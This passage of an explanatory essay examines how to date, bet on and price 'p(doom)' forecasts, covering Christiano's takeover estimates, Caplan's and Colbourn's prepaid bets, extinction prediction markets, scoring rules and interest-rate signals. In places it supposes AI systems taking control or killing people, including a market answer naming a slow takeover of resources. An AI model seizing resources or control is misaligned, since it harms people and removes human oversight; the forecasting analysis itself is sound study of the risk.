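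The most detailed example is Paul Christiano's breakdown from April 2023. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, counted ten years from the creation of "powerful AI", meaning AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete. The EA Forum post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how the parts of his breakdown fit together.

| Outcome | Probability |
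|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% |
| – later, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| – because of a takeover | 11% |
| – for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The three main outcomes overlap, so their probabilities don't add up to a total. Christiano thought AI could take over and leave most people alive. About half of the 46% covers futures in which humanity ruins its prospects without an AI takeover. The 20% is the chance that more than half of all people die, although the note in Wikipedia's table calls it human extinction.

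Christiano gave no time window for the takeover figure, but told a reader that almost all of that risk fell within the ten years. Christiano also warned that the numbers were rough guesses, and that the answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

The comments under the breakdown contain an example of how removing the time window changes an estimate. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built systems at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. If people *never* made such an effort, however far into the future, Christiano thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first.

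A forecaster can use an event-relative window without knowing when the event will happen. If AI advances faster than Christiano expected in 2023, any estimate for 2035 has to change, but his 46% estimate might not.

The disadvantage is that someone has to decide when the ten years start. AI might make programmers' labor obsolete years before it can replace nurses, so two people could agree about everything AI can do and still disagree about whether the ten years have started. And if nobody ever builds powerful AI, the ten years never start and nobody can test the forecast.

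### Adding the calendar

To turn Christiano's 46% into a dated forecast, a forecaster needs the probability that powerful AI arrives in each year, and a view of how soon after its arrival the damage would be done. The calculation goes through the possible arrival years one at a time:

P(catastrophe by year T) = sum over arrival years s of P(arrival in s) × P(catastrophe within T − s years of arrival).

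Suppose, for illustration, that powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving at the start of 2031, a 30% chance of arriving at the start of 2041, and a 20% chance of never arriving. The probability of irreversible failure then depends on how the 46% is spread over the ten years after arrival.

| By the start of | Risk spread evenly over ten years | All the risk in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 11.5% | 23% |
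| 2041 | 23% | 23% |
| 2046 | 29.9% | 36.8% |
| 2051 | 36.8% | 36.8% |

None of these numbers is Christiano's forecast, because the arrival dates are invented. The example also assumes that a late arrival would be as dangerous as an early one. A full forecast would add the risk from weaker AI before the ten years begin and the risk that remains after they end.

Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is more specific about timing than the 2023 figures were, but it doesn't include a percentage.

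In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, and says that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. That period applies to the actions, not to the deaths. Irving doesn't claim the figure is precise, and says it reflects unresolved basic disagreements about AI.

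Wikipedia's table lists the 50% as conditional on superintelligence, citing a post on X from later that month, but the essay doesn't state this condition. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of ever being built, and is the only route to this catastrophe, a conditional 50% means a 40% chance overall. Under the same assumptions, an unconditional 50% would mean that superintelligence, once built, has a 62.5% chance of killing everyone.

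In another source, from June 2026, Irving told Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that superintelligence would probably arrive in roughly two to three years but could take 10 to 20. Irving didn't give probabilities for those dates, so a forecaster would have to supply them. For example, suppose superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by mid-2029 and a 90% chance by mid-2046, and any catastrophe would follow quickly. The conditional 50% then becomes a 30% chance of catastrophe by mid-2029 and a 45% chance by mid-2046. Someone who shared Irving's 50% but was sure that superintelligence was more than 20 years away would give almost zero for both dates.

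### What undated figures are good for

An undated probability can show how hard someone thinks it is to make AI safe, regardless of when they expect it to arrive. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence. The institute expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Separately, it says it can't rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

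A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the other. A better way to control AI systems would weaken the first, while a long stall in AI progress would weaken only the second.

*My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why* also separates the size of the risk from its timing. Its author thinks a long gap between AGI and superintelligence would hardly affect p(doom) and would only delay the catastrophe. This is true only if people wouldn't use the extra years to make superintelligence safer. Irving wants to slow AI development because people might use the time that way.

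To compare people's views on safety, we still need their estimates for the same outcome. Irving's 50% is for everyone dying. Christiano's 46% is for a different outcome, and he gave only 20% for most people dying within ten years of powerful AI. Their views on the risk to human life are therefore much further apart than 50% and 46%.

Anyone who gives a probability of catastrophe also needs to say how they expect the world to respond. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares object to giving a single p(doom) and prefer a separate probability for each response society could choose. Two people might both say 80%, one because they think nobody can prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think people could prevent it but won't. Adding a date wouldn't reveal this disagreement, but two probabilities from each person would, even without dates: one for carrying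 on as now, and one for halting development until researchers find better methods.

Undated figures can also give a rough sense of what is at stake. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. The calculation contains no year, but it assumes that the catastrophe would come while most people now alive are still living. A catastrophe in 2200 would kill people not yet born, and nobody knows how many of them there will be.

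## Why does a bet on the end of the world need a date?

An undated probability can describe a belief, but nobody can settle an ordinary bet on it. Even if the bet has a date, someone who correctly predicts that AI will kill everyone can't collect, because both bettors will be dead. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction".

### Paying the pessimist first

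The way around this is a *prepaid bet*. The optimist, who expects the world to survive, hands over the stake at the start. It works in four steps:

1. The two agree on a stake, a larger repayment and a date.
2. The optimist pays the stake at once, and the pessimist is free to spend it.
3. If the world ends before the date, the pessimist has had the money and owes nothing.
4. If the world still exists on the date, the pessimist pays the larger sum.

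The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy". Like an insurer, the pessimist collects a premium, but pays out if there is no disaster rather than after one.

Without a date, the bet never reaches step four, because the pessimist can say every year that the end is still coming. The optimist never gets the money back, so the stake is in effect a gift.

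The date also determines which belief the bet is about. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone in 2035 should expect to lose a bet that ends in 2030. When the economist Bryan Caplan announced such a bet in 2017, fellow economist Scott Sumner commented, apparently as a joke, that Caplan was right because the world wouldn't end until the early 2040s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version in 2007, for two people who both expect an apocalypse but in different years. Suppose one thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and the other thinks 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value in 2020, the date of the earlier forecast, the payments reverse and the first person pays back two ounces a year until 2030.

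### The break-even probability

The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which a bettor neither gains nor loses on average. For the pessimist in a prepaid bet, it depends on three numbers: k, the repayment as a multiple of the stake; T, the number of years until the date; and r, the yearly return the pessimist could earn elsewhere. Both k and r are adjusted for inflation.

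Suppose the stake is £1. A certain payment of £k in T years costs k/(1 + r)^T today, because that sum would grow to £k if the pessimist invested it. But the pessimist has to make the payment only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − p. The bet breaks even when the expected cost equals the £1 received:

(1 − p) × k / (1 + r)^T = 1

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

Here p is the cumulative probability over the T years. A pessimist expects to gain from the bet if they think the chance is higher than p, and to lose if they think it is lower.

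Repaying k times the stake after T years is like paying interest at a yearly rate R, where (1 + R)^T = k. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly break-even probability is 1 − (1 + r)/(1 + R), or roughly R − r. This difference is the extra interest the pessimist pays, above the normal rate r, for not having to repay if the world ends.

The formula doesn't apply to an optimist who would otherwise have saved the stake. If the world ends, the savings and the repayment are both worthless. If it survives, the savings have grown to (1 + r)^T and the bet returns k. Such an optimist does better with the bet whenever k is greater than (1 + r)^T, even if they think the world will probably end. Taking the optimist's side of a prepaid bet is therefore very weak evidence of a low p(doom).

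The formula also assumes that £1 is as useful to the pessimist just before the end as at any other time, but someone with only a few years left might already have everything they want for those years. If the stake is only half as useful as usual, the break-even for a bet that repays double after 3.6 years, with r at 5%, rises from 40% to 70%. But if AI going well would make everyone rich, the pessimist would hardly notice the repayment, so the break-even is lower than the formula gives.

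### Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If uncontrolled AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky will pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation. The debt can pass to Yudkowsky's heirs, and Caplan's heirs can collect it.

Under the terms Caplan published, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would win if AI had taken permanent control but left some people alive, so the bet covers a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. He would also technically win if someone deliberately used an AI under their own control to end the world. He wrote that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

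The bet doubles the money in just under 13 years, which is equivalent to 5.5% interest a year. What it implies about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on the return he could have earned elsewhere.

| Real return elsewhere | Break-even probability by 2030 | Per year, if the risk is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 5.2% |
| 2% | 35% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, so 5% is a reasonable rate for someone who can leave money in the stock market. But shares can fall and Yudkowsky's debt is fixed, so the bet can also be compared with a safe investment. If that investment returns 2%, the bet makes sense only for someone who gives doom by 2030 at least a 35% chance. The terms of the bet don't settle which comparison is right. Caplan described his own side as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates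 stay below 5.5%".

In a comment, Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a human champion and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky said he wanted to exploit Caplan's record by getting him to bet on the world's survival. The terms required Caplan to mention this motive when he announced the bet.

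### Colbourn's bets

Gregory Colbourn, a donor and investor, supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2024 he said that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Vasco Grilo, who gives money to animal charities, put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. The payment is due in January 2028. Grilo preferred to give it to The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

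Two years later Colbourn made a smaller bet with Caplan, who paid him $250. Colbourn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*).

All three bets double the money. With a real return of 5% elsewhere, they imply:

| Bet | Stake and repayment | Years | Equivalent interest | Break-even in total | Break-even per year |
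|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100, $200 | 12.9 | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000, €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 40% | 13% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250, $500 | 3.6 | 21% | 40% | 13% |

The last row assumes that Caplan paid in late spring 2026. Any other date that year would change the total by less than two percentage points. The return available elsewhere also matters much less over so short a period. The break-even is 46% with a 2% return and 50% with no return.

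Caplan wrote that Colbourn had accepted "the same terms" as Yudkowsky. The repayment multiple and the deadline are the same, but Colbourn has less than four years to use the money, while Yudkowsky had almost 13. To break even, Colbourn needs to think the yearly risk is nearly 30 times as high as Yudkowsky needed to. Caplan did notice that he would double his own money much sooner. He added that people who fear AI should like the bet even more than in 2017, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

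Colbourn's stated beliefs fit his bet with Grilo. He said he was about 50% confident that doom would mean he never had to repay. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he thought extinction before January 2028 was slightly less likely than not. Grilo inferred that Colbourn expected to lose a little on average, but this calculation left out interest. At 5% interest, a 50% chance of having to pay €20,000 in 3.7 years has a present cost of about €8,400, less than the €10,000 that PauseAI received.

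Colbourn told others that he had made an exception on the date to get the bet agreed, and that he would be more comfortable with five years. Doubling the money over five years breaks even at about 9% a year instead of 13%.

In another arrangement, in March 2025, an EA Forum user called Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, with each payment due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive. With 5% interest and a constant risk, these payments also break even at a risk of about 13% a year. The event is different, however, because Colbourn would owe nothing if a disaster killed seven billion people and left 900 million alive.

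### Bets without a calendar date

A prepaid bet can depend on an event instead of a date. LessWrong's *Bets registry*, where members record their wagers, lists a 2008 bet in which a user called Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly "and the world doesn't end".

This is an event-relative window, so if nobody ever builds such an AI, Unknown never gets the money back. The wording also leaves out how long the world has to last after the AI appears, so a pessimist could keep asking for another year.

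Calculating the break-even probability requires guessing when the AI will arrive. Suppose it is certain to arrive in 2030. At 5% a year, $10 would have grown to $29 by then, so Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks the AI has a 97% chance of ending the world. If it arrives in 2058 instead, the $10 would have grown to $115, and the break-even probability is 89%. Any chance that the AI never arrives makes the bet better for him.

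A second way to avoid a final date is for the pessimist to pay a fixed amount every year for as long as the world lasts. If each payment is a fraction c of the stake, r is the yearly return available elsewhere, and the yearly risk is constant, the pessimist breaks even when that risk is (c − r)/(1 + c). With payments of 10% a year and a 5% return elsewhere, the break-even risk is about 4.5% a year. The optimist gets some money back each year, but each payment still has a due date, and the bet is about the risk per year, not about whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe.

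Some dates are too distant to be useful. The *Bets registry* also includes a bet between Yudkowsky and a user called MixedNuts, with $100 paid in 2012 against $200 due in 2112 if the Earth still exists in its current form, with disease, old age, work and natural birth, and most people have not moved their minds into computers. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $13,150 over a century, so whoever received the $100 has a bargain at any probability of doom. For the bet to break even at a 50% probability of doom, the repayment would have to be about $26,300, and neither bettor is likely to be alive in 2112.

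### Is it just a loan?

Sumner suggested that, apart from the publicity, Caplan's bet was a loan, and asked whether he would still owe the bank for his house after the end of the world. The economist Robin Hanson had raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's proposal in 2007. Hanson argued that such bets would only reproduce interest rates, which combine people's beliefs about the future with their preference for having money sooner. The two are very hard to separate. Yudkowsky resisted at first but later agreed.

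The objection is strong because extinction cancels a bank loan just as it cancels a bet. If the bank charges less interest than the bet implies, the pessimist is better off borrowing from the bank, however likely extinction is, and has no financial reason to bet.

One critic told Colbourn that he could borrow $10,000 from a lender and pay back about $15,000 after four years, instead of $20,000 plus inflation. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, despite his substantial assets. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise, and he might lose the cryptocurrency he put up as security. But 10% is less than half of what the bet with Grilo costs him each year, so the need for money doesn't explain why he took it.

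Caplan has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing huge sums to enjoy the last years, and he thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This argument may be fair to someone who is nearly certain that the world will end within a few years, but it is much less fair to someone who gives a 10% chance of doom within ten years. That chance is about 1% a year, so a person who would normally borrow at up to 5% should be willing to pay up to 6.1%. The increase is too small to justify a spending spree, and the person has a 90% chance of surviving and still owing the debt.

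Few lenders would offer a large loan on these terms anyway. A bank that lends for 15 years or more without security has to expect that many borrowers won't repay.

### Can the pessimist spend the money?

The pessimist benefits from the stake only by using it before the world ends. But a careful pessimist also needs to be able to repay in case he is wrong. To guarantee €20,000 after 3.7 years at a 5% return, Colbourn would have to set aside about €16,700 the day PauseAI received €10,000. He would have less money to use than if he had never bet.

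Over 13 years the gap is smaller. Yudkowsky would have to set aside $106 to guarantee his $200, which is $6 more than he received.

*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, an EA Forum post about what we can learn from interest rates, applies similar reasoning to investors. A bet on AI arriving soon ties up an investor's capital until it loses its value because everyone is either dead or rich. An investor who expects this has a reason to spend more now and no reason to bet.

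One suggested remedy is to settle the bet on the agreed date but give the pessimist another year to pay. The pessimist could then spend everything before that date and earn the repayment afterwards. A critic replied that this only moves the date back by a year. The extra year does let the pessimist earn money after both sides know the result, but the remedy works only for someone who can earn the full repayment in a year, in an economy that AI may have changed completely.

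The pessimist could also offer security that they can keep using during the loan. A reader of Jones's article objected that anyone who can borrow only up to the value of their possessions might as well sell them and spend the proceeds. In the same Econlib discussion, the writer Gwern Branwen answered that a person who borrows against a house can spend the loan and still live in the house.

### Will the pessimist pay?

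Jones thought the main obstacle to such bets was the pessimist's trustworthiness. For a 12-year bet on the collapse of US government debt, he suggested a pessimist who offered security could get $1 today by promising about $2 later, while one without security might have to promise $4. At 5% annual interest, the first bet breaks even at a 10% chance of disaster and the second at 55%. This difference comes entirely from the optimist's fear of not being paid, and it arises even if both sides' beliefs about the disaster are the same.

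Someone who strongly believes the world will end soon has less reason to save, which makes them a worse borrower. Sam, one of Caplan's readers, argued that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor was connected to his devotion to the idea of AI risk. Another reader, Ted Sanders, thought the bet's value depended most on whether both sides would remember it and bother to settle in 2030.

Grilo calculated that his money would grow by a factor of 1.20 by January 2028 if he invested it in shares returning 5% a year. The bet promised to double it, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised payment to do as well as he would with shares. He expected 90%. Since he considered extinction extremely unlikely, almost all of the missing 10% was doubt about whether Colbourn would pay.

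A critic argued that if Colbourn thought the world was almost certainly doomed and that money could help save it, he would be irrational to repay, and should instead spend everything and worry about his reputation later. Colbourn rejected this reasoning. He put the probability of doom at about 60%, and said that AI is so dangerous because people damage what everyone shares for short-term gain. Grilo said he was more confident of being paid because Colbourn's motive was altruistic.

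For larger sums, Colbourn considered offering a house he owned in Manchester as security. One adviser warned that a court might treat the contract as unenforceable gambling, or as a home loan that broke lending rules, and that forcing the sale of a house can be difficult. Putting the money in escrow, where a third party holds it, would have tied it up. Bruce published a template for the agreement with Colbourn, hoping a ready-made contract would make such deals easier to enforce, but didn't claim it guaranteed payment.

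### Betting to make a point

Public bets also attract attention, which may be worth more to a bettor than the stake. One of Caplan's readers complained that Caplan and Yudkowsky were showing their sincerity about the most important questions of the day by betting sums that were trivial relative to their incomes. Yudkowsky could lose $200 without noticing, so he might have made the bet because of a small error in his beliefs, or as a joke.

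Colbourn's stakes were larger. He said his main reason for betting was to reduce the chance of doom. He thought that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, and that the bet would succeed if it persuaded even one more person to take the near-term danger as seriously as he did. He also wanted to show that he was willing to back his words with money.

A critic on the EA Forum thought it was slightly harmful to accept bad odds for the publicity while presenting the bet as a statement of belief, because other people can then no longer learn much from the odds. Colbourn denied that the odds were bad for him. He gave himself a 50% chance of never having to repay, and expected his investments to more than double by the end of 2027 if the world survived.

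That second expectation makes the bet almost useless as evidence of his p(doom). If Colbourn's money would more than double anyway, (1 + r)^T is greater than k, and the break-even probability is below zero. He would gain from the bet even if he thought AI posed no risk. Grilo, with the same contract and a 5% return, needed to worry only about being paid. Two people who agreed on the probability of catastrophe could therefore both accept this bet if they disagreed about Colbourn's investments.

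Colbourn said he wanted to bet against an "e/acc", short for effective accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and dismisses fears about it. Grilo and most of the others who responded belonged to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Before the bet with Grilo, Colbourn had spent almost a year on X offering to bet up to $250,000 and had found one taker, for about $30. He said in 2024 that he had tried and failed to interest Caplan. Caplan wrote in 2026 that nobody since Yudkowsky had tried to make the same bet with him until then, and he paid a stake of a thousandth of Colbourn's maximum.

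## Can markets and scoring rules put a price on doom?

A prepaid bet needs two people who have found and trust each other. A prediction market lets strangers bet through a platform that holds everyone's money. For an event with a deadline, the platform sells two contracts. "Yes" pays $1 if the event happens in time, and "no" pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one will pay, so the platform can sell the pair for $1. If one trader pays 10 cents for "yes" and another pays 90 cents for "no", observers usually read the price of "yes" as a 10% probability.

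For human extinction, that reading is wrong.

### What an extinction contract is worth

Suppose traders keep their contracts until the platform settles them. "Yes" pays only when everyone is dead, so it is worth nothing to its owner. "No" pays if humanity survives, but its owner has to wait for the money. If p is the probability of extinction within T years and r is the yearly return available elsewhere, then today

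value of "no" = (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T.

With a very small p and a 5% annual return, "no" is worth about 82 cents over four years, 61 cents over ten, 38 cents over 20, and less than 3 cents over the 74 years to 2100. With no end date, the platform never pays anyone, so "no" is also worth nothing.

The platform needs two buyers who will together pay $1. For a 20-year contract, one will pay nothing and the other at most 38 cents, so nobody trades.

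Long waits also discourage trading on ordinary events. At a 5% annual return, even two people who are certain of opposite results will trade only if the contract settles within about 14 years. An earlier deadline can fix this for ordinary markets, but not for extinction markets. Even if the deadline were tomorrow, "no" would be worth 1 − p and "yes" would be worth nothing, so together they would be worth less than $1.

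### Interest, loans and resale

A platform could invest the stakes and add the interest to the payout. "No" would then be worth 1 − p for any deadline, but "yes" would still be worth nothing. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly proposed that if $10 today is worth $100 in 2050, a $100 bet for 2050 should tie up only $10. Another reader asked what anyone could hand over after an AI apocalypse that would be as useful as $50 now.

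Lending traders the money to bet makes the price even less informative. Someone who buys "no" with an interest-free loan pays nothing today. If humanity survives, they collect $1 and repay the loan, so they gain at any price below $1, even if they think extinction is likely. A loan doesn't help someone who buys "yes", because they must repay it if humanity survives and can't collect their winnings if it doesn't. The price of "yes" therefore falls toward zero whatever traders believe.

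Traders can have a reason to buy "yes" if they plan to resell it. Someone who pays 5 cents today can make a profit if alarming news raises the price to 10 cents next month. But the last owner of "yes" can't gain, so a trader who thinks ahead won't buy it just before the deadline. Traders who expect to find no buyers then won't want to buy it slightly earlier either, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the present.

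Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a question on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly in a play currency called mana. The question is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but Manifold is due to cancel it and return the stakes at the start of 2027. Until then, gains and losses count toward each trader's balance. Traders are therefore betting on how the price will move, and they don't have to hold "yes" until humanity is wiped out.

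### Do the prices rise with the window?

People trade on extinction, and forecasters answer questions about it on Metaculus, which gives scores instead of taking bets. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, by the Metaculus user jzima (2017), covers extinction from any cause. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, by lbiii (2024), covers near-extinction caused by AI. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by will_aldred (2024), uses a window that starts when AGI arrives.

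| Site | Event | Window | Figure | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity (Yudkowsky's question) | before 2030 | 13% | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity (another user's question) | before 2030 | 5% | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity (four questions) | before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 | 12–13% each | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI kills over 5% of people | before 2030 | 5% | March 2025 |
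| Metaculus | Extinction from any cause | before 2100 | 1% | November 2025 |
| Metaculus | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | before 2100 | 2% | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Extinction from any cause | five years after AGI | 2% | October 2025 |

The Manifold prices don't form a believable curve. Yudkowsky's question about 2030 had the same price as other questions about dates up to 120 years later. If the price on the other 2030 question was right, the risk more than doubled by 2060 and then almost stopped growing, which someone who expects a single dangerous transition could believe. But a trader who bought "no" for 2150 would have to wait more than a century for the payout, so few people have a reason to correct that price if it's wrong.

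The prices for different outcomes also conflict. Manifold's price for AI killing more than 5% of people before 2030 was 5%, while Yudkowsky's question about extinction by AI was at 13%. The first probability can't be lower than the second, because killing everyone would also count as killing more than 5%. Commenters on Manifold noticed that a question about extinction from any cause before 2030 also traded below the question about AI alone.

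A single question with several deadlines can prevent some of these contradictions. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* asks about a million deaths, and its traders divide 100% among seven deadlines and "never". Adding up the February 2026 prices gives these cumulative probabilities:

| Before | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
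| Probability | 3% | 10% | 15% | 22% | 36% | 47% | 78% |

The total can't fall, but the implied hazard rate is still odd. It is about 4% a year in the late 2040s, less than 1% a year from 2050 to 2075, and 3.5% a year after that. Only eight people had traded, so this pattern probably reflects a few small purchases rather than a theory of AI risk.

Metaculus's 2% chance of extinction within five years after AGI is hard to reconcile with its 1% chance of extinction by 2100. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive by 2095, the chance of extinction by 2100 should be at least about 2%. The gap could come from rounding or from different people answering the two questions, about 1,700 on one and 142 on the other.

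A median also hides disagreement. In October 2024, when 70 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%. For the mean to be that high, the upper half of the forecasters must have averaged roughly 25%.

Another Metaculus question, *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), covers only timing. In February 2025, its median date was March 2046, with a quarter of the probability before late 2032 and a quarter after January 2101. Multiplying the share of probability before each date by the overall probability of AI extinction before 2300 gives the probability of extinction by that date. An overall probability of 8%, for example, would mean 2% by late 2032, 4% by March 2046 and 6% by January 2101. But nobody can score the timing forecast, because the question applies only if everyone is dead.

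AI forecasters have produced more orderly numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which Harford wrote about. AIRO takes the median of four leading AI models' forecasts of the chance that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. On 10 September 2026, the median was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts imply a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year until 2030, 0.3% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% from 2051 to 2100.

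A smooth curve can still be inaccurate. By July 2026 an AI model had matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, but the benchmark can't measure how well models predict a catastrophe that has never happened. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Why traders treat the markets as polls

Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions about AI catastrophe. One reader called many of them "mana-weighted polls", referring to Manifold's play money. Traders can't benefit if "yes" turns out to be right, so they buy it mainly to express an opinion, and those with more mana can express theirs more strongly. On a question about how AI would kill everyone if it did, the leading answer was a slow takeover of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic, but no trader could collect on either.

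Some contracts could still pay "yes" owners in unusual circumstances. The Manifold question about extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans. If everyone had moved their minds into computers by then, "yes" owners could collect, provided Manifold still existed.

Scoring forecasters instead of paying them leads to the same difficulty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p but reports q. A common rule, the logarithmic score, gives them ln(q) if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. On average they expect

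p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q equals p, so they do best by reporting what they believe. But a dead forecaster has no use for a score. Without the first term, the best report is q = 0, whatever the forecaster believes.

In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus acknowledged these biased incentives and said it encourages people to give their true beliefs anyway. Many probably do, since few of today's forecasters expect to compare scores in 2100. In that case, the scoring adds little, and their answers are about as informative as answers to a careful survey.

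### What long-term interest rates might reveal

Other markets might contain information about doom even if nobody can trade it directly. People have less reason to save if they expect to die soon or to become very rich. If many people expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that economists could therefore use real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to forecast when AI will transform the world, either by causing human extinction or by raising economic growth above 30% a year. By January 2025 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

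A bond that pays $1 in T years is useful to the lender only if the world survives that long. In a simple model where extinction risk changes nothing else, lenders demand an extra yearly return equal to the average hazard rate over the life of the bond. Three people who all say "10%" but have different time windows in mind therefore expect different interest rates.

| What the 10% means | Extra return, 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 50-year bond |
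|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over the next ten years, and the same yearly risk afterwards | 1.05 points | 1.05 points | 1.05 points |
| 10% over the next ten years, and no risk afterwards | 1.05 points | 0.53 points | 0.21 points |
| 10% over the next 50 years, at a constant rate | 0.21 points | 0.21 points | 0.21 points |

A p(doom) of 10% with no end date doesn't predict any particular rate.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an EA Forum post using 30- to 50-year real interest rates. Those rates were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. The paper uses 10-, 15- and 20-year inflation-linked government bonds from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. It also estimates real rates in 89 countries by subtracting professional inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields.

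In those data, higher real rates tend to come before faster economic growth. Chow and colleagues note that the observations overlap and that this comparison is only a correlation, so they also study how rates respond when growth forecasts change. The claim about doom depends much more on theory than the claim about growth does, because no bond market has ever gone through a period when most investors expected extinction.

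Even if the theory is right, a high interest rate could mean that investors expect a boom, a catastrophe or some of each. It's hard to tell the two apart using stock prices, because the paper finds that even expected growth has an unclear effect on them. An extra percentage point of interest would also be hard to notice, given that the real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to above 2% in 2023, while central banks were fighting inflation.

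Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the growth half of the argument, because economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect more of the goods they already have may save less. But they might save more if they expect AI to bring new goods they badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life. Rates could then stay low even if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

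Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a different reason for rates to rise. In the paper's model, households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, because being rich at that point has strategic value, and this competition pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. A rise in rates might then mean that investors expect to live through the arrival of AI and want a larger share of what follows.

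Another critic doubted that people who fear extinction would borrow and spend. They may instead save for the futures in which they survive, just as a losing card player plays as if the right card might still come, because no other plan can win. This fits how many worried people behave, but it doesn't fully answer the theory, which requires only that they save somewhat less.

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects. Low rates are some evidence that most investors don't expect either extinction or explosive growth soon. They provide very little evidence about a small risk, or about one that begins after the bonds mature.

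### Scoring forecasters before the deadline

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts without waiting for the event. It has three steps:

1. An organizer recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two separate groups.
2. Each forecaster predicts the median forecast of the other group.
3. The organizer compares the prediction with that median and pays more the closer it is.

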